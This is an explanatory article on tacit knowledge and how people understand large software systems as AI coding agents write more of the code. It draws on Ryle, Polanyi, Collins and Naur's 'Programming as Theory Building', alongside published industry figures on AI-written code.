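# Tacit knowledge and human comprehension of large software systems

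## Large codebases and who changes them

A large software system is a program or group of cooperating programs that many people build and keep changing for years or decades. Examples include operating systems, payment networks and hospital record systems. Most of the work comes after the first release, when programmers fix faults, add features and adapt the system to new machines and laws. They use the code and knowledge that is not in it, such as why a part was written the way it was, which customers rely on some odd behaviour, and which changes would run without error but still be wrong. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, whether or not anyone could. Comprehension is a person's understanding of code, judged by what they can predict, explain, justify or safely change.

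Programmers worried about losing such knowledge long before AI wrote any code. Since late 2025, AI systems have taken over much of the coding, and the people responsible for a large system may now approve changes that none of them wrote.

### One change, from request to running system

Source code is the text of a program, written in a language such as Python or C that people can read and other software translates into instructions for the machine. A system's codebase is all of its source code, plus its tests, configuration (settings such as the address of a database) and change history.

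Suppose that an online shop charges its customers' cards through a bank. When a charge fails, the shop's software waits thirty seconds and tries once more. Customers dislike the wait, and someone in customer support asks for a shorter one. The request goes onto a shared list of work, and a programmer, Ruth, takes it up. She searches the codebase for the word "retry" and finds this line:

`RETRY_DELAY_SECONDS = 30`

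On her own copy of the codebase, where her changes can't affect the shop, she replaces 30 with 5. Then she runs the test suite, a set of small programs that each run one part of the system and check the result against what their writers expected. Every test passes, including one that uses a simulated bank to refuse the first charge and accept the second, then checks that the customer pays exactly once.

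Ruth saves her work as a commit, an entry in the codebase's history that records the changed lines, who changed them, the date, and a short message that person wrote. Programmers keep commits in a version control system, usually Git, which lets anyone on the team list every commit that changed a given line, or reverse a commit. The message doesn't have to explain why Ruth made the change, so she can write just "Shorten retry delay."

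Next Ruth opens a pull request, a proposed change that must be approved before it joins the shared codebase. A colleague sees the old line beside the new one, along with the results of the test suite, which a server has rerun. This step is code review, in which someone or something other than the author reads and approves the change. Teams want code review to find faults, and they also want a second person to know the code. The colleague asks why the delay was thirty seconds. Ruth looks up the commit that introduced the number. It is nine years old, its message is "add retry", and its author has left the company.

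Finally, suppose the bank treats a second charge to the same card within twenty seconds as likely fraud and blocks it. Ruth's change is then wrong, but the code runs and every test passes because the simulated bank in the tests has no such rule. Somebody on the payments team may know about the rule, and if the colleague thinks to ask there, the pull request stops. Otherwise, the colleague approves it, Ruth merges it into the shared version of the code, and the company deploys the new version, installing it on the machines that serve its customers. Careful companies deploy to a small fraction of customers first and watch the error counts, so they might notice the blocked charges within the hour and restore the old version.

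Ruth could hand nearly all of her part to a coding agent, an AI system that reads, edits, runs and tests code with little or no human help. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text after training on a great deal of it. The model cannot open a file by itself, so a surrounding program, called a harness, sends it the request and a list of available commands. The model replies with a command, such as a search for "retry", and the harness runs it and returns the result. This cycle repeats for minutes or hours until the model reports that the job is done.

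People still have work to do at the start and end of that cycle. *Agentic Programming* (2026), an entry on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes programmers writing the prompts, often with saved documents of guidelines attached, and afterwards reviewing the code and examining the test results. The entry distinguishes this from vibe coding, in which people never look at the code and even forget that it exists, and from the older use of language models to complete lines while a person types. With an agent, Ruth would type one sentence and have a pull request to read a few minutes later.

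### The size of the thing

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone, dates from 1991. It passed 40 million lines in early 2025, counting comments and blank lines. A new release comes out every nine or ten weeks, and around two thousand people contribute to each.

Google keeps most of its software in a single codebase, which Potvin and Levenberg, both then at the company, described in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016). In January 2015 it held about two billion lines in nine million source files, with a history of some 35 million commits. On a typical workday, its more than 25,000 developers committed 16,000 changes and automated systems committed another 24,000. Automated changes were therefore already routine at Google by 2015, although the systems making them mostly followed rules that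 engineers had specified in advance.

Someone who read one line a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would finish the Linux kernel in about five and a half years and Google's 2015 codebase in about 280. The code would also keep changing in the meantime. Google's developers changed roughly 15 million lines a week in 2014, which would take about two years to read at that pace. Nobody understands all of a codebase this size, and nobody did before AI; people know parts of it and know whom to ask about other parts.

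### Who writes the changes at the end of 2026

Google has published the longest run of figures on how much of its code AI writes. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, the share was 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent by the autumn of 2025 and 75 percent in the spring of 2026, with human developers reviewing the AI-written code. These figures cover only new code; people wrote most of the two billion older lines. Google has not explained whether it counts lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes, so nobody can safely compare its percentage with another company's.

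Other firms report similar numbers. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Snap put its share of AI-generated code at 65 percent or more. Meta's target for the first half of 2026 was for 65 percent of the engineers in some teams to write over three quarters of their committed code with AI. Such a target is evidence of what managers want, and it gives engineers a reason to use AI whether or not it helps.

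Many programmers date the change to November 2025. *November Inflection* (2026), also on Fowler's website, links that date to Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5, a model programmers used through the company's harness, Claude Code. On that page, the programmer Simon Willison says the model was only incrementally better but crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which it could solve many harder coding problems. The page also includes the recollection of a programmer with almost four decades of experience, who wrote their last line of code by hand some time in late 2025 without realizing it was the last, and who still ships software.

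The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how often a person has to step in. If a programmer tells an agent which file to look in, corrects its first attempt and approves the second, AI has written all of the code, but the programmer has steered the change. The leading AI companies have begun to publish figures on how often people step in, mostly about their own research departments, where staff use agents more heavily than almost anywhere else.

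OpenAI has published two sets of figures. The first appeared in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour; before June they had done less than the humans did. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks whose outcome it could not establish. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people "still set our research priorities" and judge which results to pursue.

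According to that report, several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel where humans answered. Staff said that agents were very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

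The second set came in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October the agents finished, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely between kinds of task, which explains the word "jagged" in the title. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks of monitoring a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so 46 percent is a poor guide to how an agent would do on work picked at random. A researcher may never give an agent a task they expect it to fail, and will give it a harder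 one after seeing it succeed.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, measured human involvement in individual code changes. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, the code that real users depend on, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it did find automation of some components in which "humans remain involved".

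Anthropic publishes a different measure. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's September figure, which depends heavily on what counts as leading. Outsiders have trouble checking such figures even when the company gives them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had high-level access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed more than one interpretation.

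These figures all come from companies that build or sell AI, and a bank or a hospital may be well behind them, but nobody reports a falling share.

The steps that humans still perform now limit how fast software is developed. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, worked for days on a large feature, ended up with an enormous pull request, and concluded that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Economists see a similar pattern in the aggregate. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains on single coding tasks translate into smaller gains in releases. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

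Their explanation is that human effort is a weak link in the chain, and they put a number on it: an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This quantity measures how easily one input can take the place of another. At zero the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other; at high values they are interchangeable. What 0.25 would mean is easiest to see in the standard textbook formula, with AI effort *A* and human effort *H* given equal weight (an assumption made here only for illustration):

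output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort, AI effort and output all start at 1, doubling AI effort alone raises output to about 1.21, and unlimited AI effort raises it only to 1.26. The estimate describes the tools and working habits of the period the economists studied, and it would no longer fit a company that dropped human review altogether.

### Three questions

When Ruth made her one-line change, the codebase contained the number 30 but not the reason for it. The following sections examine how much of the knowledge needed to change a system well can be found in its text by a careful reader, human or machine.

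In the example, somebody in the payments team knew the bank's rule, and perhaps the programmer who left did too. This remaining knowledge is held in people's heads, in old messages and in a team's habits. It matters a good deal how it gets there, whether writing it down preserves it, and what happens to it when people leave.

The last question is about oversight, people's ability to judge changes to a system and stop the wrong ones. Ruth's colleague knew only a little about payments, but that was enough to ask a useful question. When agents write most of the changes, a team may end up understanding less of its software than its work requires, which some engineers call comprehension debt. What could the team still check, and what would it have to take on trust?

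## Tacit knowledge: the unwritten and the unwritable

The shop's thirty-second delay is there because the bank blocks a second charge to the same card within twenty seconds. Whoever chose thirty could have quickly added this missing reason in a comment beside the number. But suppose someone on the payments team glances at Ruth's change, feels that something is off, and needs ten minutes to work out what. A comment that would give a newcomer the same unease about the next bad change would be much harder to write.

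Both cases involve tacit knowledge, because people use something they haven't put into words. The bank's rule is unwritten knowledge, which somebody could record. The ability to spot a bad change may be unwritable knowledge, which some philosophers think nobody could record. A company that lacks unwritten knowledge can ask its staff to write down more of what they know. If the knowledge is unwritable, the company has to keep the people who have it or give newcomers enough time to work alongside them.

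### Knowing how and knowing that

The modern argument starts with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which separates knowing that something is so (that the Romans had a camp in a certain place) from knowing how to do something (prune a tree, tie a reef-knot). It makes sense to ask for a person's reasons for believing a statement, but not for their reasons for being good at cards. People who know how to do something tend to do it well, but doing it well isn't enough, since a well-regulated clock keeps good time and nobody calls it intelligent. Skilful people also watch for their own mistakes, correct them, and learn from what others do.

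Ryle argued against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that every intelligent act consists of two acts, considering a rule and then carrying it out. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks. Ryle's main objection is that if this were true, nobody could do anything intelligently.

1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a proposition about how to do it, and must consider it intelligently.
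2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So, by the supposition, they must first consider a further proposition about how to do the considering.
4. That further act needs another before it, and so on without end, which means nobody could begin.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle points to two places where the regress arises in ordinary life. The first is choosing a rule. A man about to rescue a swimmer knows thousands of maxims, including some about cooking, and he needs good sense to call up a relevant one. The second is applying a general rule to a particular situation. A soldier can agree with every strategic principle in Clausewitz and still be a poor general. Ruth's company might have a rule that nobody changes how the shop charges cards without asking the payments team, but she would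 still have to see that a retry delay falls under it. If the company added a list of settings that count, someone would have to notice when a new setting belonged on the list.

Ryle accepted that some skills can be put into words, but he denied that having the text is what makes someone skilled. Two of his examples are Aristotle, who extracted rules of reasoning from what people already did well, and Izaak Walton, who did the same for fishing. The computer scientist Peter Naur later drew on Ryle in claiming that a program is a theory in its programmers' heads.

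Half a century later, Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They based part of their case on grammar. Someone who knows where the station is knows, of some place, that the station is there. Similarly, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. They replied to the regress argument that people can use knowledge without stopping to consider it. Someone who turns a handle to open a door knows that turning it opens the door, but doesn't stop to think about that fact. If that is right, an intellectualist can drop step 1 and keep the rest of the view.

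The obvious objection is that a spectator who has watched a thousand cyclists can know that *this* is a way to ride and still fall off at once. Stanley and Williamson answer that a cyclist knows the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which is roughly how someone who can act on the fact knows it. Critics have complained that this reintroduces ability under another name. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, found no reason to take the proposal seriously, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes it as highly contested. Ryle's opposing argument is also disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* records a continuing controversy over how to reconstruct it.

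If Stanley and Williamson are right, the payments programmer's ability to recognize a bad change is knowledge of facts, and the company loses information when that programmer leaves. But writing that information down might not have helped much. The fact might be that *this* is how to read such a change, where "this" means something only to a person watching it done. On either theory, a document could contain every relevant truth and still leave its reader unable to act on it. The dispute is about what a skill is, and resolving it would settle less about documentation than one might hope.

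### More than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, popularized the term "tacit knowledge." In *The Tacit Dimension*, he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." His example is a familiar face, which people can recognize among a million others, usually without being able to say how.

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) noted that people can tell what they are attending to, but that they also rely on a great deal while attending to something else. Readers rely on the letters while attending to the sense, and if they stare at one letter they lose the sense. Polanyi calls this reliance subsidiary awareness and holds that whatever people know in this way, they know tacitly. A colleague who feels uneasy about a code change may likewise be relying on the age of the file, an odd name and a missing test while attending only to whether the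 change looks right.

The slogan leaves the word "can" unexplained. Is it that nobody can tell everything at one time, or that some of it nobody could ever tell? Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, raises this question about the face, and it is sharper still for Polanyi's other favourite example, the bicycle. Cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance. Yet in *The* *Logic of Tacit Inference* Polanyi himself supplies the rule. A rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve on that side, and its radius *r* should grow with the square of the speed *v* and shrink as the angle of tilt *α* increases:

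*r* ∝ *v*² / *α*

In elementary mechanics, the missing constant is one divided by the acceleration due to gravity, which is 9.8 metres per second squared. A rider travelling at 5 metres per second and tilting by a tenth of a radian (about six degrees) needs a curve with a radius of about 26 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is about 102 metres. So if the formula is what cyclists know, somebody has written their knowledge down. But it won't help a beginner, who would have to measure the tilt and redo the calculation several times a second.

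### What stops people telling

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins tried to clear this up by asking what prevents people from making each piece of tacit knowledge explicit. Collins, who has spent decades watching scientists learn from one another, found three kinds of obstacle.

Relational tacit knowledge stays tacit because of how people happen to relate to each other. Someone may be keeping a secret. An expert may assume that the learner already knows something, which Collins calls mismatched saliences, or may not realise that one of their own habits matters. Sometimes pointing at a machine is quicker than describing it. Sometimes a full record would take more effort than it is worth, as with the old warehouseman who can't list his stock but can walk straight to any part a customer describes. People could write down any one of these things if they had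 a reason to, but not all of them at once, because they can't foresee everything that others won't know.

Something can be tacit in this sense for one person and not for another. The bank's rule may be explicit in a contract, unspoken among the payments team and unknown to Ruth. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) asks anyone who uses his categories to specify for whom the knowledge is tacit, and when. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks these cases deserve more attention than Collins gives them, because they show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is.

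Somatic tacit knowledge stays tacit because of the human body, in which Collins includes the brain. Examples are balancing on a bicycle and touch-typing, which many people do fluently without being able to draw the keyboard from memory. Collins imagines a cyclist on an asteroid with almost no gravity, where the bicycle would topple so slowly that the rider could steer by following instructions in a booklet. He makes a similar argument about chess. Masters see patterns they can't fully explain, and IBM's Deep Blue beat them by calculating more moves ahead, with a few rules of thumb to narrow the search. Collins concludes that if a machine can do a task by following a formula, human limits kept people from using the formula, not anything mysterious about the knowledge.

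Thornton objects that Collins has described tasks when he meant to describe knowledge, since a robot that can ride a bicycle makes no difference to how a child knows how to ride one. The objection seems right, and it matters for software. A company that only wants its bugs fixed may not care whether the fixer works by hunch or by exhaustive search, but a company that wants to know what its own staff understand can't learn that from a machine's success at the same job.

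The last kind is collective tacit knowledge. Collins thinks it is located in a society and that individuals pick it up by living there. Keeping a bicycle upright is somatic, but riding one through traffic also takes a feel for what other road users expect, such as how to catch a driver's eye at a junction. These expectations differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. A written list of them would go out of date, and readers would still have to judge which entry fitted the case in front of them, as Ryle would have predicted. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins says only that people cannot make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", and he allows that some genius may explain it tomorrow.

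Some of his evidence is out of date. In 2010 he argued that any deep artificial intelligence would have to make sense of a paragraph with the letters of most words scrambled, as readers can, and know, as a copy editor does, that this one paragraph should stay uncorrected. Language models can now do both, and driverless taxis negotiate city traffic. These systems learned from vast records of what people had written and done, not from social rules that someone had written down. What they learned is stored as billions of numbers that nobody can translate into advice. A machine can therefore acquire some knowledge that people have never managed to write down, but its owners may still have no written explanation to give a new employee.

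Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins's evidence shows social interaction but doesn't justify his claim that some knowledge belongs to the group itself. This makes a small difference for software teams. If Turner is right, a team's knowledge is what each member has learned from dealing with the others, and no separate store of it survives when they all leave.

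### A laser and a bomb

Collins came to the subject by studying British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser in the early 1970s. This was a new gas laser that American laboratories already had working. He visited six of the seven British laboratories, which could work from published papers and written instructions. Thornton reports that nobody built a working laser from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had got some crucial part of the knowledge through personal contact.

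One laser builder, Bob Harrison, knew that the wires from the upper capacitors (which store the electric charge) to the upper electrode had to be "short". He made them what he considered short, and the laser failed. Collins watched him discover that "short" meant so short that he had to hang the heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame. Physicists later worked out that the wires' inductance, their opposition to changes in current, was what mattered, and the missing knowledge could then be written down as an accepted limit of eight inches.

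So the study is good evidence that the publications of the day were not enough, but much weaker evidence that no publication could have been enough. Collins now classes much of what the laser builders knew as relational. Some of them were also guarded, answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing.

Some of the builders made lasers with short wires before they knew that the wires' inductance mattered, only because they were copying a design that had them. Thornton asks in what sense they *knew* anything about the wires. Similarly, the programmer in Ruth's shop who typed 30 may never have heard of the bank's rule, and may have copied the number from an older project where it happened to work. Interviewing the programmer would then recover nothing, because the programmer never knew the rule.

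MacKenzie and Spinardi made the bolder claim in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. If design work stopped everywhere and the last designers retired without training successors, they argued, a country that wanted the weapons again would have to do something closer to inventing than to copying. They drew on the history of how the bomb spread and on the recollections of weapons designers, who described relying on judgement where equations and computer simulations were not enough.

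The history partly supports them. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet copy was not ready to test until 1949. Britain, which had scientists at Los Alamos during the war, decided to build a bomb in 1947 and tested one in 1952. The original American project had taken about three years. But both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium in economies damaged by war, so the dates can't show how much of the delay came from missing know-how. An American experiment points the other way. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public sources, and by 1967 they had a credible design. But they never had to build the bomb, and building is where one would expect tacit knowledge to matter most.

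The bomb is a better candidate for unwritable knowledge than Harrison's case. Harrison lacked a measurement, which can be written down. The bomb's designers were describing a sense of when to trust a calculation, and someone would still have to judge when a rule for that applied.

### Five things a programmer knows

Much of what programmers call tacit is like the length of Harrison's wires. Suppose the shop has a stock service, a separate program that holds an item for a customer for two minutes and then releases it. The payment service must finish all its retries within those two minutes, or the shop may sell the same item twice, but nobody has written this down. If somebody knows it, it is relational knowledge, and one sentence would be enough to record it.

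A naming habit is nearly as simple. A team may start the name of every function that contacts the bank with `remote_`, so that readers know the function might be slow. Members could put this rule in a style guide, or have a program reject names that break it. But they couldn't specify in advance the best name for a function unlike any they have written before. Choosing that name takes a little collective knowledge, because a good name depends on what the team will take it to mean at the time.

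Knowing whom to ask is mostly the warehouseman's kind of knowledge, though it looks like a social skill. A programmer who couldn't list everyone's expertise can still say at once who understands refunds. The company could compile a directory, but would have to keep it current. The directory would probably leave out who gives confident wrong answers, which people know but prefer not to write down. Collins would call that concealed knowledge, which is still relational.

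The debugger's hunch is more mixed. A programmer sees a burst of errors and goes straight to the cache, the store of recently used data, before checking anything else. Asked why, they may remember that the last two bursts also came on the hour and that the cache caused both, which is knowledge they simply hadn't written down. Any part of the hunch they can't explain resembles a chess master's pattern recognition, which Collins counts as somatic. Another person, or a machine, might find the same fault without the hunch by checking every possible cause in turn.

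The hardest of the five is a sense of what fits a design. Ruth might fix a slow page by letting it read directly from the payment database. The fix works, but an experienced colleague rejects it because "we don't do that here". The colleague can easily explain some of the reasons, such as who is allowed to see card details. But the next proposal will be different, and the colleague will have to decide whether the old reasons apply, how much untidiness the team will tolerate this month, and when to make an exception. This judgement is the closest software comes to Collins's collective knowledge, and to the good sense that Ryle thought no further rule could supply.

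By this sorting, three of the five are mostly unwritten, and so are parts of the hunch and the sense of fit. The philosophers' dispute is about the rest. The five examples were chosen to illustrate the classification, so they can't show how common each kind is. There is a little evidence from medicine. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed Collins's book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), had filmed doctors and patients during routine visits and interviewed them afterwards about the recordings. Most of their comments were about things they hadn't noticed at the time, which he classed as relational. Interviews favour that result, because people can only report what they can put into words.

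Programmers can't sort their own knowledge by how it feels, either, because, as Collins points out, the three kinds usually occur together and seem the same to the person who has them. A programmer who says "I just know" might have a rare skill that can't be communicated, or might never have been asked to explain. The easy way to find out is to ask, write down the answer, and see whether a newcomer can use it on a case the expert didn't mention.

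Research on coding agents tends to use "tacit" for anything undocumented. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, applies the word to business rules and conventions that developers absorb but never record, and describes a system that turns such rules into text for agents to use. This is the weaker sense of the word, since whatever such a system extracts was unwritten rather than unwritable.

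## Naur's claim that a program is a theory in its programmers' heads

The best-known argument that programmers have knowledge they can't write down is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), an essay by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. He held that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, which he called a theory. He considered source code and documentation secondary products, and argued that a team could have all of them and still be unable to change the program well.

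Naur took the word "theory" from Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, argue about it and answer questions about it. Having a theory also requires knowing how its general principles apply to particular cases. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a student must know that force equals mass times acceleration, see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognize other things it applies to.

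### A compiler and a factory monitor

Naur started from two cases that he knew first-hand or from people who did. The first concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's work. Under a contract, group A gave group B the annotated program text, a great deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

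Group B's programmers worked out how to add the new features and sent their proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had not used facilities built into the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed them at length. Instead, it had proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives that stayed within the existing structure.

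With that help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in its organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible, but "amorphous additions of many different kinds" had made it entirely ineffective.

The second case is a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The producer's programmers who installed the system and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was being designed. When something went wrong, they relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had documentation and full guidance from the producer's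 staff, but they regularly got into difficulties. The producer's programmers traced these to misunderstandings of the documentation and easily cleared them up.

### From the cases to the claim

According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond any documentation. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, justify why each part is as it is, and respond constructively to requests for changes. In the online shop, such a programmer could connect the retry delay to the bank's fraud rule and explain why it is thirty seconds and not twenty-one. If told that customers dislike the wait, the programmer might suggest showing them a message instead of shortening the delay.

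Naur accepted that programmers can write down reasons, but someone still has to judge whether a given reason or design rule is relevant to the situation. A further rule for judging relevance would lead to Ryle's regress, because someone would have to judge whether that rule was relevant too.

The third ability carries most of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The world that a program serves keeps changing, so people will have to modify the program.
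2. Programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways that all work, but only some of these fit the program's design. If the changes don't fit, the program decays.
3. To find a change that fits, a programmer must see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
4. Nobody can reduce this kind of resemblance to rules or criteria, any more than they can for human faces, tunes or the tastes of wine.
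5. Texts can pass on only what people can reduce to rules or criteria.
6. So a program stays in good condition only while people who have its theory control the changes, and newcomers cannot get the theory from texts alone.

Naur never states step 5, but he needs something like it when he moves from knowledge that people can't express as rules to knowledge that they can't express at all.

Newcomers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, just as music students learn an instrument by playing it under supervision. Naur therefore wanted companies to stop treating programmers as replaceable parts and give them permanent positions and a status like that of engineers or lawyers.

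He also called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls its modifications, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, so its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team could revive the program by rebuilding its theory, but Naur called doing this from the documentation alone "strictly impossible". He advised discarding the program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more and was more likely to produce a viable program. He expected a team that kept the old text to feel torn between loyalty to it, with all its obscurities, and the theory they were building.

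### How well the steps hold up

The first two steps are hard to dispute, although a company may decide to accept some decay. Step 3 is plausible too, and the compiler case illustrates it well. But the case doesn't show that documents must fail. The documentation did discuss the facilities that group B overlooked. The blogger codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, infers that both groups had the same information but only group A knew which parts of it mattered. Collins would call this a case of mismatched saliences, which group A overcame mostly by telling group B which facilities to use.

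Naur can reasonably reply that group A could give that advice only after seeing group B's proposals, and that nobody can write down in advance the answer to every proposal a future programmer might make. Complete documentation is therefore unachievable in practice. But this doesn't show that any particular piece of the theory is impossible to write down, so it doesn't establish Naur's claim that the theory "could not conceivably be expressed".

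The monitoring case is weaker. The fault-finders differed from the other programmers in years of experience as well as in what they had read, so the case doesn't show which difference mattered. Experts are also poor judges of what documentation would help a newcomer. And the fault-finders did rely on one document, the annotated program text.

Telephones can now recognize their owners' faces, which bears on step 4. As with language models and driverless taxis, nobody can read off the criteria from what these systems have learned. Naur was therefore right that people can't state such criteria, but a grasp of similarity doesn't have to be "inextricably bound to human beings", as he said the theory of a program was. It is less clear whether a machine could learn the similarities that matter in one program. Developers of face recognition have millions of labelled photographs, but a program has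 only one history, and usually nobody has marked which changes fitted the design.

The unstated fifth step is the weakest. Law students gradually learn from the examples in old judgments to recognize which precedent fits a new dispute, though no textbook gives them a complete rule for it. A codebase with its recorded changes is also a collection of examples, so a careful reader might learn things from it that nobody stated explicitly.

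In *Dave's Paper Notes*, a programmer's published reading notes, Dave defends Naur by arguing that a board game's rulebook can explain strategies, but no amount of reading can replace playing against experienced people. That seems true of people, but in 2017 the program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing only against itself. Programmers who inherit abandoned code can also learn by running it, changing it and seeing what breaks. The comparison is limited because the rules of chess define winning, while a change that ruins a program's design can still pass its tests.

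### Reviving the dead

Programmers still argue about the advice to throw dead programs away. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, says Naur is "dead wrong". Large companies often have codebases that nobody there knows any longer, and Goedecke has taken over several. He starts by understanding one path through the program from end to end, then branches out with careful changes. He thinks rewriting from scratch is often impossible, because a large system with users has thousands of quirks that no team could reproduce. Successful rewrites replace the old system one small piece at a time, which requires modifying it first.

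Part of this disagreement may come from the size of the programs involved. Naur's example of a large program had 200,000 lines. Goedecke notes that the compiler GCC had about 100,000 lines in 1987 and more than fourteen million in 2015. Starting again may have been sensible advice for programs of the size Naur knew.

Jani Hartikainen, who writes the blog CodeUtopia, thinks Goedecke has misread Naur's essay. Hartikainen's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) accepts that people can learn an unfamiliar codebase, but distinguishes this from recovering the original theory, including the thinking that led to the code. Hartikainen also notes Naur's qualification that a new team would almost always have "at least some knowledge" of the old theory, and thinks even a general familiarity with web applications counts.

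On this reading, Naur's claim holds but matters less. A company only needs its new team to be able to explain, justify and modify the program. By Naur's own test, a team that can do all three has a theory of the program, even if it differs from the original team's. The original theory is irreplaceable mainly where a reason came from outside the code and left no trace in it, as with the shop's retry delay, and even there the bank could supply the reason if someone thought to ask.

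An unusual test of revival came in October 2026. In *Executable Archaeology of Programs That Model Programming*, Shrager, Pitman and Golec (2026) describe getting two long-dead programs running from printed listings. One was Herbert Simon's Heuristic Compiler of 1961, whose listing filled 94 pages. The other was KBEmacs, a programming assistant that a team at MIT had built by 1984, with a listing of about 34,500 lines. Anthropic's Claude Code did most of the programming, in about six hours of machine time. The Heuristic Compiler reproduced the examples in Simon's 1963 paper, and KBEmacs reproduced one of the six sequences in its original self-test.

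Some of this work looks like recovering a theory. The Heuristic Compiler at first failed on one of Simon's published examples. The team found that the listing described one routine in two ways, and the program always tried the same kind of description first and gave up when that failed. When the team removed the first description, the program produced exactly the published code. The numbering of the punched cards in a later listing suggested that someone had added that description after Simon obtained his result. The team could therefore explain the program's behaviour and part of its history from its text and the published papers.

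But Naur ruled out revival from documentation alone, and here Pitman, a member of the original KBEmacs team, advised on the software layer that KBEmacs needed to run on a modern machine. The goal was also to reproduce old behaviour. Naur considers a program dead when nobody can respond intelligently to new demands, and nobody made new demands of these programs.

Agents have also made it easier to follow Naur's advice to rewrite. But he recommended rewriting because a team builds a theory by solving the problem again. If an agent does the rewriting, the company's programmers may understand the new code no better than the old.

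### Could a coding agent have the theory?

Naur wrote about people, and some later writers define the theory as something only people can have. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026), for example, treats it as the understanding held by humans whom an organisation can deploy. That definition is sensible for a company worried about its staff, but it excludes machines from the start, so it is only worth asking whether a machine has the abilities Naur attributes to someone who has the theory.

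Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that language models train on the products of theory-building, which can never be the theory itself. He quotes Ryle's comparison with a farmer's path. Walking along a finished path is nothing like digging it, and people who only read Euclid's *Elements* don't see the labour by which Euclid found his proofs. Dave says it is an illusion when a model seems to explain a program.

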